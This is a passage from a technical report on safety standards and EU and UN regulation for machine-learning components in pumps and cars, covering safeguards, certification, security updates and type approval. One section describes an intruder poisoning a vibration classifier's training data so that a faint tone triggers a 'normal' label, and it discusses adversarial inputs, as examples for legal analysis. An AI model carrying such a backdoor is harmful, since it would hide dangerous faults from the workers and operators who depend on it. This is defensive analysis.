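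TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026) contains examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

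A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to the British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal*. The group would help most by producing a definite list of methods that an assessor can accept for class II.

### Safeguards around the model

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model less responsibility. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises three designs from the draft of TR 5469: a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits the model's outputs, and several models that vote.

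In a backup arrangement, a monitor checks for signs of trouble and either switches to a simpler controller or shuts the equipment down. At the Fadhili gas plant, for instance, the learned agents could return control to ordinary feedback loops. This works only if the monitor detects the trouble. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when a model has many inputs, and that classifiers often fail without warning, giving wrong outputs with high confidence.

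A supervisor, also called a safety cage, allows any model output within fixed limits. It only needs to detect when an output is outside those limits, without diagnosing the cause. Tight limits can make the model pointless, because the supervisor then determines most of what the machine does. With wide limits, the supervisor may react too late, since a heavy machine keeps moving after the controller orders it to stop. The designer therefore has to calculate the states from which the machine can still reach safety, and the supervisor has to intervene before the machine leaves them.

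Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two recognisers each misread 1% of signs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01% of signs. If a tenth of each model's errors have a common cause, such as snow that neither developer had in the training data, both are wrong on about

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.11\%$$

That is eleven times as often. Developers can reduce the overlap with separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, but they have to test for shared errors before claiming any benefit.

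A human decision is a fourth safeguard. Flehmig and colleagues show operators the uncertainty of each forecast and let them overrule it, which is reasonable when people have minutes to act. But they trained and tested the models on hydrogen releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, because no public dataset exists for the relevant space inside a ship. Operators on a real ship would need new evidence that the uncertainty figures are right. A person also cannot be the main protection when there may be only seconds to act, as when a pump bearing is breaking up.

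### The pump with a conventional vibration trip

Suppose the pump normally vibrates at 2 mm per second and becomes dangerous to people nearby at 12. The plant installs a trip, a simple device with its own sensor that cuts the motor's power at 9. The classifier can also cut the power. Its switch is wired in series with the trip's, so neither device can keep the motor running once the other has cut the power.

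The classifier may recognise a damaged bearing at 3 mm per second, weeks before the trip would react. If it misses the damage, the trip stops the pump when vibration reaches 9 mm per second, so the plant loses a bearing but nobody gets hurt.

This arrangement lowers the accident rate, which is the number of dangerous faults per year multiplied by the probability that the trip fails. Suppose a dangerous fault develops once every five years and the classifier catches 85% of faults early.

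| Trip fails in | Accident interval with a working classifier | Accident interval if the classifier misses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of demands | 3,300 years | 500 years |
| 5% of demands | 670 years | 100 years |

Suppose the plant needs an interval of at least 500 years. The better trip meets this target even if drift has made the classifier useless. The cheaper trip meets it only while the classifier works, which makes the classifier part of the safety case. The plant should therefore choose its trip as if it had no classifier.

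The separate sensor matters as well. If both devices shared one sensor, a soft pad that halved the readings would delay the trip until the true vibration reached 18. In the hydrogen system, the models and the shutdown share sensors. The models cannot block the shutdown, but they add little protection against a faulty sensor.

This solution requires a safe state and a simple physical sign of danger. Stopping a pump that cools a reactor may not be safe. In that case, the classifier should only be able to request a switch to a standby pump, and a conventional interlock should keep the first pump running until the second delivers enough flow. If a dangerous fault changed only the pattern of the vibration and not its strength, a fixed limit would miss it, and the classifier would have to carry the safety function itself.

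### The car with a misread sign

Some errors in a driverless car are as easy to catch as excessive vibration. If the planner orders a turn with a radius of 20 metres at 80 km/h, the sideways acceleration would be

$$a = \frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{22.2^2}{20} \approx 25 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is about 2.5 g, and ordinary tyres on a dry road can sustain roughly 1 g. A conventional monitor can block the command using only the speed and the steering angle.

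A monitor without independent information about the road cannot detect that a speed limit sign has been misread as 80, because 80 is a valid limit, the car can drive at that speed, and the recogniser may be very confident. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, which would detect a silent failure of the AI and trigger a safe state. This is a sound structure for a safety argument, but it shifts the burden of proof to the monitor's makers, who have to show which failures it can detect.

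A map is the obvious second source. Suppose the car always obeys the lower of the two limits from the camera and the map.

| Situation | True limit | Camera | Map | Car drives at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a permanent sign | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Outdated map | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Camera misreads an 80 sign | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30, needlessly slow |
| Camera misreads a temporary sign at roadworks | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80, dangerous |

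The rule works in the first two cases. In the third it causes a nuisance that could be dangerous on a fast road. In the fourth, the map matches the misreading, so the car gets no warning in a place where workers may be standing beside the lane.

Emergency braking can reduce the harm but not remove it. Braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 km/h stops within 6 metres, while one at 80 km/h needs 41 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the faster car reaches the pedestrian at about 57 km/h, even if the brakes respond instantly. If the braking function uses the same camera as the sign recogniser, glare or dirt may disable both.

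The maker could detect roadworks by other means, such as a live feed from the road authority, or exclude them from the conditions in which the car drives itself. Otherwise the sign recogniser carries part of the safety function. A recogniser that reads 99.9% of signs correctly is far from good enough on its own, because at ten signs an hour it makes an error every 100 hours on average.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

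When a model carries part of the safety function, its maker needs evidence about the model itself. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is the main guide to producing that evidence. It covers safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, and focuses on machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two earlier standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a weight. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are dangers that arise even though every part works as designed, such as when a car misreads a snow-covered sign. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

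The maker begins by turning vehicle-level safety goals into requirements for the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points, including functional requirements, the definition of possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. For the sign recogniser, a goal such as "do not exceed the speed limit" could become a maximum rate of misreading speed limits as higher than they are, set separately for rain, darkness and snow.

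The maker also has to consider properties of the model that affect safety. Egawa and Mariani name robustness, verifiability and interpretability among the properties in TR 5469, whose general framework ISO adapted for vehicles. For the sign recogniser, robustness would mean that it still reads a dirty or tilted sign correctly.

Datasets have their own life cycle, with steps for safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For example, the safety analysis could identify a lack of images of snow-covered temporary signs as a dangerous gap in the dataset. The requirements would then specify how many such images the developer needs and from which countries, and verification would check that the finished dataset contains them. This life cycle addresses a central weakness of earlier standards, which did not cover faults that exist only in the data.

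The maker combines the results in an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The case can include both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. For the sign recogniser, the maker might argue that upward misreadings are rare enough in the permitted conditions, citing test results, the dataset analysis and the comparison with a map. An assessor could challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that the map does not help at roadworks.

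The maker's duties continue after sale. They include planning for operation, collecting field data, evaluating new risks and periodically reviewing the assurance argument. Countermeasures can include retraining, followed by new validation, approval and deployment. If field data showed that a new type of temporary sign confused the recogniser, the assurance argument would no longer hold, even though the model had not changed.

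ISO states that it could not set detailed requirements for processes or products in ISO/PAS 8800 because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document therefore sets no maximum error rate for a sign recogniser, so two makers could both follow it and accept different risks. ISO already lists it for revision.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law specifies when an outside body must examine a learned safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers machines and separately sold safety components, including software. It does not apply to cars and car parts subject to type approval. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

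Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists product categories for which the maker cannot declare conformity without involving an independent body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technologies. Learned safety components meet both conditions.

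A classifier that keeps learning in the plant and protects workers clearly belongs on the list. It is less clear whether a frozen classifier does, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. A manufacturer that treats a frozen classifier as exempt takes a legal risk, especially if it plans to retrain the classifier regularly.

The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. These records would help engineers investigate a missed bearing fault, which may not be possible with an IEC 62443 log alone.

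### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the product laws listed in the act's Annex I, and that law requires an independent assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the act's dates, its treatment of machinery and its definition of a safety component.

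A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pump optimiser therefore counts if a wrong command could burst a pipe beside workers, even if its maker calls it an efficiency tool.

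| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products that remain directly under the act, and equivalent requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

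Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until standards for those requirements exist, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show conformity. EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on exactly what the Commission adds. The same pump classifier could fall under the AI Act itself in a waterworks but would fall under the Machinery Regulation in a factory machine.

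Vehicles were already outside most of the act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the act affects type-approved vehicles only indirectly, because lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules. No such rules existed in February 2026. Meanwhile, approval authorities and test organisations use standards such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as references for the state of the art.

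Article 15 of the AI Act is the closest the EU has to a general rule on the reliability of learned components. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness can include backup or fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity measures must address data poisoning and manipulated inputs where appropriate. Article 15 sets no thresholds, so the appropriate level depends on the use and on the standards that assessors accept.

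Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in that Act. The maker still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

### Reading a safety certificate

A product's safety certificate may not cover its learned component. For example, the pump's trip could have a SIL 2 certificate while the classifier beside it has none. The table shows how much different kinds of evidence can establish.

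| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 certificate for a trip | The trip meets a stated SIL under stated conditions | Whether the classifier works |
| ISO 26262 certificate for a chip or operating system | The platform can run software up to a stated ASIL | Whether the network's outputs are correct |
| Assessment of a developer's process under ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer manages data, testing and field monitoring systematically | Whether a particular model is safe enough |
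| Assessment of a product under ISO/PAS 8800 | The assurance argument holds for a named model, function and set of conditions | Performance in other conditions or after retraining |
| Statement that a design follows TR 5469 | The developer has considered the usage level and technology class | Conformity, since TR 5469 has no requirements to certify against |

A car could run an untested sign recogniser on an ASIL D processor and operating system. The processor would reliably carry out the recogniser's calculations even when the recogniser misread a speed limit of 30 as 80. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate or its report specifies the model version, the safety function, the conditions of use and any safeguard the result depends on.

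## Who must correct industrial equipment after it is installed, and how?

In the EU, the manufacturer has to offer security updates for industrial equipment, and the plant operator decides when to install them. This arrangement works well for flaws in a learned component's code but less well for errors in its model, because the law may not treat a model error as a security problem and the manufacturer may lack the data to correct it.

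The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets out the manufacturer's duties. It covers hardware and software sold in the European Union, including components sold separately. A manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells a pump controller under its own name is therefore responsible for the whole controller, including any trained network it bought from another developer. If it finds a vulnerability in the network, it must tell the network's developer, deal with the problem itself and share any fix it has written.

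The Act excludes products that fall under the EU's main vehicle safety regulation, so carmakers follow other rules for their vehicles. It does cover the robots that weld cars.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a classifier in the cloud counts as part of the product if the controller's manufacturer runs it and the controller cannot perform one of its functions without it. A separate service to which the plant uploads recordings does not count. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the European Commission's guidance excludes remote software that the user merely accesses. Two plants could therefore use the same model, but only one would have rights to security updates under the Act.

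### What the manufacturer has to provide

A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. The rule applies to each unit, so a controller that leaves the factory in 2030 needs every relevant patch issued since the design was finished. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the Commission has made clear that products need not be entirely free of vulnerabilities.

The product must also be updatable. Consumer devices should normally install security updates automatically, but the Act's recitals exempt industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The manufacturer still has to tell plants about vulnerabilities and supply the updates without delay.

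After the sale, the manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials, test the product regularly, accept reports from outsiders, and publish information about vulnerabilities it has fixed. Security updates are free unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new functions, so that nobody has to accept a new feature to get a fix. This is difficult with a trained model, because new weights that defeat an attack can also change how the model classifies ordinary recordings. A manufacturer could argue that separation is not feasible, but the plant would then have to recheck the classifier's normal performance to get a security fix.

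The support period must reflect how long customers are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. According to the recitals, industrial control systems often stay in use for much longer. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which describes the Commission's draft guidance, stresses that five years is not the standard period for every product. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must remain available for ten years or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

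A manufacturer that promises 15 years of support for a learned component may have to retrain the model in year 14. To do that, it needs the training recordings, their labels and a working copy of the training software, as well as the archived source code.

A manufacturer that releases a substantially changed version of its software may limit security fixes to the newest version only if existing customers can get that version free and without paying to adapt their equipment. If the new version's neural network needs a faster processor than the installed controllers have, the manufacturer must keep correcting the old network.

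### Equipment sold before December 2027

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The obligation to report attacks began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers older products.

| Controller | Must the manufacturer report attacks? | Do the other requirements apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold before 11 December 2027 and not substantially modified afterwards | Yes | No |
| Sold before that date and substantially modified afterwards | Yes | Yes |
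| Sold on or after that date | Yes | Yes |

A substantial modification is a change that affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. An update that only reduces a security risk does not normally count. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the guidance for making routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate work. The guidance does not bind courts, but Jones Day expects authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

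Retraining the pump classifier to resist a manipulated input would therefore usually be an ordinary security update. But an update that lets a classifier stop the motor, when before it only raised alarms, changes what the controller is for. The manufacturer would then probably have to assess the product again, unless it foresaw the change in its first risk assessment.

Plants keep controllers for decades, so for many years most installed equipment will be in the first row of the table. Its manufacturers must report attacks, but the Act does not require them to supply a fix.

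### Reporting since September 2026

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer sends these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the second notification.

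The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, explains that the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty. When the reporting platform opened, it did not record the time of awareness for exploited vulnerabilities, so manufacturers need their own records to prove it.

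The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the weakness, and it will be hard to be reasonably certain of this when a classifier has been fooled. When a bearing breaks after weeks of "normal" classifications, the cause could be a pad under the sensor, drift or a gap in the training data. Part 4-2 of IEC 62443 does not require the vibration samples to be stored, and without them nobody may be able to identify the cause. Manufacturers will probably report stolen passwords and corrupted files far more often than manipulated inputs, regardless of how often each occurs.

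Weaknesses that researchers find through good-faith testing do not trigger the duty to report. A break-in at the manufacturer can trigger it before any customer is attacked, if the break-in affects development or maintenance in a way that could increase the risk to users. The Act's example is malicious code in the channel that delivers updates. An intruder who alters the training recordings creates a similar danger, so the manufacturer should report that too.

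### Turning part 4-2 into a European standard

The easiest way for a manufacturer to show that it meets the Act will be to follow a harmonised standard, once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had cited none for the Act by late July 2026.

European committees are amending IEC 62443-4-2 for this purpose. The draft supplements the requirements with acceptance criteria, the evidence a supplier should provide and a full evaluation method. Consultation on the draft closed on 5 June 2026, and the catalogue entry for the IEC amendment lists publication for August 2027. Publication then would leave four months before the Act applies in full, and the EU would still have to cite the standard.

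An annex matches each of the Act's product requirements to clauses of part 4-2. The match is good for updates, but the rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities has no corresponding technical requirement. For that rule, the annex refers to the supplier's development process under part 4-1, which starts from the supplier's own threat model. Following the amended standard would therefore be weak evidence that a machine-learning model resists manipulated inputs.

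The annex does not cover the Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities after sale. Those rules correspond more closely to part 4-1, which also has a draft European amendment.

### From the supplier's fix to the running pump

Three parts of IEC 62443 divide the work of updating. Part 4-1 requires the supplier to check that an update removes the vulnerability it targets without causing regressions, document the update, and deliver it so that customers can verify its origin. Part 4-2 covers what the device must be able to do. Part 2-3 describes patch management, including how the operator tracks, tests and schedules patches.

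The draft amendment requires every component to accept updates. At security level 2 and above, the component or its surroundings must verify an update's origin and integrity before installation. These levels also require automatic downloads, notices of new updates, or installation on request or on a schedule. The draft recommends, but does not require, automatic return to the earlier version if an update fails.

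Suppose researchers find a flaw in the library that runs the pump classifier. The correction would go through these steps:

1. The supplier builds the controller's software with the repaired library and confirms that the classifier gives the same verdicts as before on a set of stored recordings.
2. It signs the update and publishes it with instructions and a description of the risk.
3. The plant checks its inventory for affected controllers and decides how urgent the update is.
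4. Its engineers try the update on a spare controller, including the command that stops the motor.
5. They install it during a maintenance window. The controller checks the signature first.
6. They confirm the new version number, the settings for each pump and the shutdown.

The signature check during installation cannot replace the supplier's and the plant's own tests of the classifier.

### Why plants patch slowly

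Many industrial processes run continuously, and engineers have to plan an outage well in advance. A failed update can stop production or disable a protective function, so careful operators test each update first. They may also have to wait for the control system's supplier to approve an operating system patch, since they could lose support if they install it earlier.

Suppliers find updates difficult as well. Risto, Sethi and Katara (2025), in *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies*, surveyed 12 companies in mid-2024. Seven were large makers of equipment such as cranes, elevators and mining machinery, and five provided them with software or support. All seven manufacturers already had a development process that complied with part 4-1, and some had certificates. Yet the three practices that respondents most often called challenging were managing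 security updates, managing security across the company, and designing products securely.

Respondents gave three reasons. Suppliers often deliver embedded software as one complete image and cannot patch one library separately. Equipment may have a poor network connection or none. And the people who use it are often not qualified to install updates. The sample is small, mostly from Northern Europe, and drawn largely from a project on automating compliance, so it cannot reliably show how common these problems are across the industry. But these companies were better prepared than most, so others probably have at least as much difficulty.

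If a learned model is part of a complete software image, a plant that wants a better classifier also has to replace and retest the network software and control logic. A separate, signed model file would allow a smaller update.

Maintenance windows usually cause more delay than the supplier does. Let $L$ be the time needed for approval and testing, and $T$ the interval between planned shutdowns. If updates appear at random times, the average delay between release and installation is

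$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

A plant that needs two months to prepare an update and shuts down once a year installs it an average of eight months after release, and 14 months at worst. If the supplier released its fix two weeks sooner, the average exposure would fall by only two weeks. If the plant could install updates every month, the average delay after release would fall to two and a half months.

The Act requires the manufacturer to offer an update but does not require the plant to install it. If the plant waits until its next shutdown to install the update, it needs other protection in the meantime, such as a locked pump room, a closed network port or a return to the fixed vibration limit. The manufacturer's 72-hour notification must describe measures users can take, and for many plants these will matter more at first than the update.

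### Is a model that can be fooled a vulnerability?

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a vulnerability note covering all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step search for a network's weights. An attacker who can influence the input can make such a classifier give a wrong answer. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended training on manipulated inputs together with ordinary layers of defence.

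A warning about a whole technique is hard for a plant to act on because it does not identify which product to patch. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability at the level of the individual product, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of the product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions.

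In EU law, a "cyber threat" includes any event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people, even if no one breaks into a computer. A recital of the Act also names data poisoning and adversarial attacks as "AI specific vulnerabilities" that manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider in their risk assessments. Recitals do not create duties, but they help to interpret the law, and this one makes it difficult to argue that only faulty code can be vulnerable.

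Suppose the inference software that loads the pump's model file has a memory error, and a specially prepared file lets an attacker take over the controller. This ordinary vulnerability can be listed in a public database, plants can check their bills of materials for the affected library, and the supplier can repair the code without changing the model's weights. If an attacker uses the flaw, the manufacturer must report it within 24 hours of becoming aware.

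Suppose an intruder has poisoned the model by altering the training recordings so that the classifier labels any signal containing a certain faint tone as normal. Anyone who knows the tone can use it to trigger that label, so the model has a flaw that a threat can exploit. This fits the definition well, even though every line of code is correct.

The poisoning is hard to discover because nobody outside the company is likely to list a flaw that exists in one manufacturer's data, and ordinary tests will not contain the tone. Once the manufacturer knows, it must promptly restore a clean earlier model or train a new one, and it should stop shipping the poisoned version. If it cannot establish when the tampering began, it cannot be sure which earlier model is clean.

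The third case is a classifier that was trained soundly but that an attacker can fool with a carefully chosen vibration. No known update fully prevents such misclassifications. The word "susceptibility" describes this problem exactly. But if every such susceptibility counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no manufacturer could lawfully sell a neural network for this purpose, because researchers have known about the general problem for years.

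Under the Commission's interpretation, manufacturers must judge exploitability case by case and may take existing safeguards into account, according to Sorena AI's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a summary of the Commission's answers to common questions. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 treated a vulnerability as known when it appeared in a prominent public database.

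The sensible reading is that a demonstrated attack on the particular product can block a sale, but a general weakness of neural networks does not. Suppose a researcher publishes a vibration pattern that hides bearing damage from this controller in eight out of ten attempts on installed pumps. The manufacturer then knows of a practical attack, but it could still argue that the weakness is not exploitable if an independent trip would stop the pump anyway. It could make the same argument if its instructions require a locked room, but not if the plant fitted a lock that the instructions did not call for.

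A database entry should not be the only test of whether a manufacturer must correct a flaw. Databases work well for software libraries that many products share, but a manufacturer may be the only one to have measured how often its model fails under attack. If it could ignore those results because they were unpublished, it would have a reason to keep them secret.

When the weakness is a vulnerability, the manufacturer must respond in proportion to the risk. The Act refers to fixing or mitigating vulnerabilities, so an update does not have to make the model immune. The supplier could instead add a check against the motor's current, or a fixed limit that the classifier cannot override.

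Disclosure is less complete because the duty to publish details of a vulnerability begins only once a security update is available, and in these cases there may never be one. Buyers then depend on the product's instructions, which must mention known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant security risks. ETSI's standard for AI security is clearer and calls for developers to inform operators of threats the developers cannot resolve.

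An error that no attacker could use is outside the definition. If the classifier misses cavitation in one type of pump, the plant may have a claim under its contract or safety law, but the Act gives it no right to a free correction. The same retraining could therefore be mandatory after a published attack but optional after a complaint about accuracy. Plants should use purchase contracts that require the supplier to correct poor performance.

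### Who can fix a model tuned on the plant's own data?

Many classifiers need adjustment on site. If a plant retrains its copy on its own recordings, the supplier no longer has the exact model that runs there. When the supplier sends an update to fix a vulnerability, installing it may overwrite the local training, but keeping the local model may leave the vulnerability in place.

A plant that tunes a model only for its own pumps does not become a manufacturer under the Act, because it does not market the model. The supplier remains responsible for the controller it sold, including the tuning function, because it intended the controller to be trained locally. But the supplier can hardly guarantee a fix for weights it has never seen. The law is much less clear about who must make an update work with the local model than about who must offer the update.

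Correction is easiest when the supplier and the plant are responsible for separate parts. In Ney and Wehn's pump method, every pump uses the same network, and the installer sets one factor for each pump. The supplier can correct the network. The plant should then set the factor again from recordings of normal operation, because the old value may not suit the new network.

If the plant has changed the model's weights, someone must repeat the local training on the corrected base model. The supplier can do this if the plant shares its recordings, though these may reveal how the process works. Otherwise the plant needs the supplier's training tool, its own labelled data and staff who can judge the result.

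The draft of part 4-2 supports the second option because it requires controllers, from level 2 up, to protect the plant's own keys, which they use to verify the plant's data and extensions. A plant could sign each locally trained model with such a key, so that the controller would accept it and reject an intruder's model. The plant would still have to test each model before signing it.

A supplier that builds a model for one customer may treat it as tailor-made and agree with the customer to charge for security updates. Before signing the contract, the plant operator should establish who will keep the training data, who will retrain the model after a security fix, and how long that service will last.

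### Signatures on long-lived devices

The cryptography used to check updates may become obsolete while the equipment is still in use. The supplier signs each update with a private key, and the controller verifies the signature with a matching public key stored in its memory. Anyone who can forge the signature can install a false model, which the controller will record as a valid update.

Older controllers may still verify updates with 1024-bit keys for RSA, a common signature method. Cryptographers have long considered these keys too weak, and NIST disallowed them for creating new signatures after 2013. Plant operators may not know which method and key length a 15-year-old controller uses, so they should ask the supplier.

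The supplier can sometimes send a new public key in an update signed with the old one, if it does so before an attacker can forge the old signature. Many devices do not allow this. According to the draft of part 4-2, hardware often protects the supplier's keys against any change during normal operation. This stops intruders from replacing the keys, but it can also stop the supplier from replacing a weak one. The plant operator then has to block remote updates, install files by hand from a source verified in another way, or replace the controller.

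## Who must correct vehicles on the road, and when is new approval needed?

In the EU, the United States and China, the manufacturer must correct a dangerous vehicle. In the EU, it must first check whether the update affects the vehicle's type approval. In the US, it can release the update without permission. In China, it must file the update with the authorities and sometimes wait for approval. The UN rules that the EU applies are unclear on whether a machine-learning model needs new approval if its weights change but it still does the same job.

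The EU duty comes from Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the framework law on type approval. A manufacturer whose vehicles present a serious risk or do not conform to their approval must immediately take corrective measures, which can include a recall, and inform the approval authority. If the manufacturer does nothing, national authorities can order a recall. A sign recogniser that often misses temporary signs but only controls a dashboard warning may pose no serious risk and still conform to the approval, in which case the manufacturer can correct it but does not have to.

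### The update rules in UN Regulation No. 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, sets out how a maker must manage software updates but does not require it to issue any. As under R155, the authority first audits the maker's management system, here for software updates, and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. It can then approve the maker's vehicle types. R156 defines software as digital data and instructions, so it covers a model's weights as well as the code that runs them.

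The maker has to know which software matters for which approval. R156 therefore uses an identifier, the RXSWIN, for all the software that contributes to approval under one UN regulation. The X is replaced by the regulation's number, so a car with driver assistance approved under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) would have an R171SWIN. For each identifier, the maker keeps a register of software versions with integrity validation data. According to Glama's *UN R156*, an online copy of the regulation, these data may be checksums or hash values. Both are short codes calculated from a file, and changing a single model weight changes the hash.

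An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port, but it does not show exactly which version of a machine-learning model the car runs. Under the original text of R156, the maker has to change the number only if an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN can run different model weights. A maker that does not store RXSWINs in the car must instead declare its software versions to the authority and renew the declaration whenever they change, which tracks retrained models more closely. The speed warning required in the EU may have no RXSWIN, because it is approved under an EU regulation.

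For every update, the maker records the purpose, the systems that the update may affect, which of those systems have type approval, and whether the update affects the requirements or parameters of those approvals. The record also includes whether the maker asked an authority to approve the update, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update during a journey could be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car while it is being installed. Before installation, the user must be able to learn the update's purpose, the changes to the car's functions, the expected duration and any functions that will be unavailable. Afterwards, the car or the maker must notify the user whether the update succeeded. A description of the changes such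 as "improved recognition of temporary signs" would probably be enough, though it would leave out any signs that the new version reads less well.

### Same function, new weights

Suppose a maker retrains its sign recogniser to read snow-covered temporary signs. The camera, the surrounding code and the list of signs stay the same. R156 requires the maker to consider three points before release:

- **Whether entries in the information package need to change.** This package is the technical file behind the approval. If it describes the recogniser only by its function, every entry remains correct. If it names the model version, one entry is out of date.
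- **Whether the test results no longer cover the vehicle.** The approval tests used the old weights.
- **Whether a modified function affects the approval.** The car still reads speed limits and warns the driver, so the maker can argue that the function is unmodified.

The case depends on the test results. With conventional software, an engineer can often show from the design that a change cannot affect the tested function. For example, a repair to the radio does not change how the car recognizes road signs. An engineer cannot show this from the design after retraining, because any changed weight may have contributed to any tested output.

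Suppose the old version misread 20 of 1,000 test signs and the new one misreads 12, including five that the old version read correctly. The function is the same and its average performance has improved, but the old test results still list those five signs as read correctly, which is no longer true.

On a strict reading, every retrained model has to go back to the approval authority. On a looser reading, the maker can repeat the approval tests itself and, if the car passes, conclude that the approval still holds. The strict reading fits the wording better, since a test result applies only to the version tested, but it would burden authorities with many harmless updates. The looser reading is practical, but approval tests use only a selection of signs and can easily miss a regression. How many tests the maker should repeat is a separate technical question.

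The maker is the first to decide whether an update affects any approval. If it concludes that the update does not, it records its reasons and can release the update without asking the authority. The authority may not examine those reasons until it next audits the management system, which could be years later.

### Proposals to close the gaps in R156

UNECE has since revised R156 through the 01 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists an April 2026 proposal to update the regulation's interpretation document to match. The interpretation document gives non-mandatory guidance on how manufacturers can show compliance and refers to ISO 24089, a 2023 standard on vehicle software updates.

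Two further proposals bear on retrained models. One would amend 13 UN regulations, including those on emergency braking and driver assistance, to make manufacturers describe the hardware and software that influence performance. Template wording reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs would let the testing body "uniquely identify the configuration", including software versions and system parameters, and attach these details to its test report. A model's weights influence performance. If the report named them, nobody could treat a retrained recogniser as the configuration that passed the test, but the authority would still have to decide what to do about the difference.

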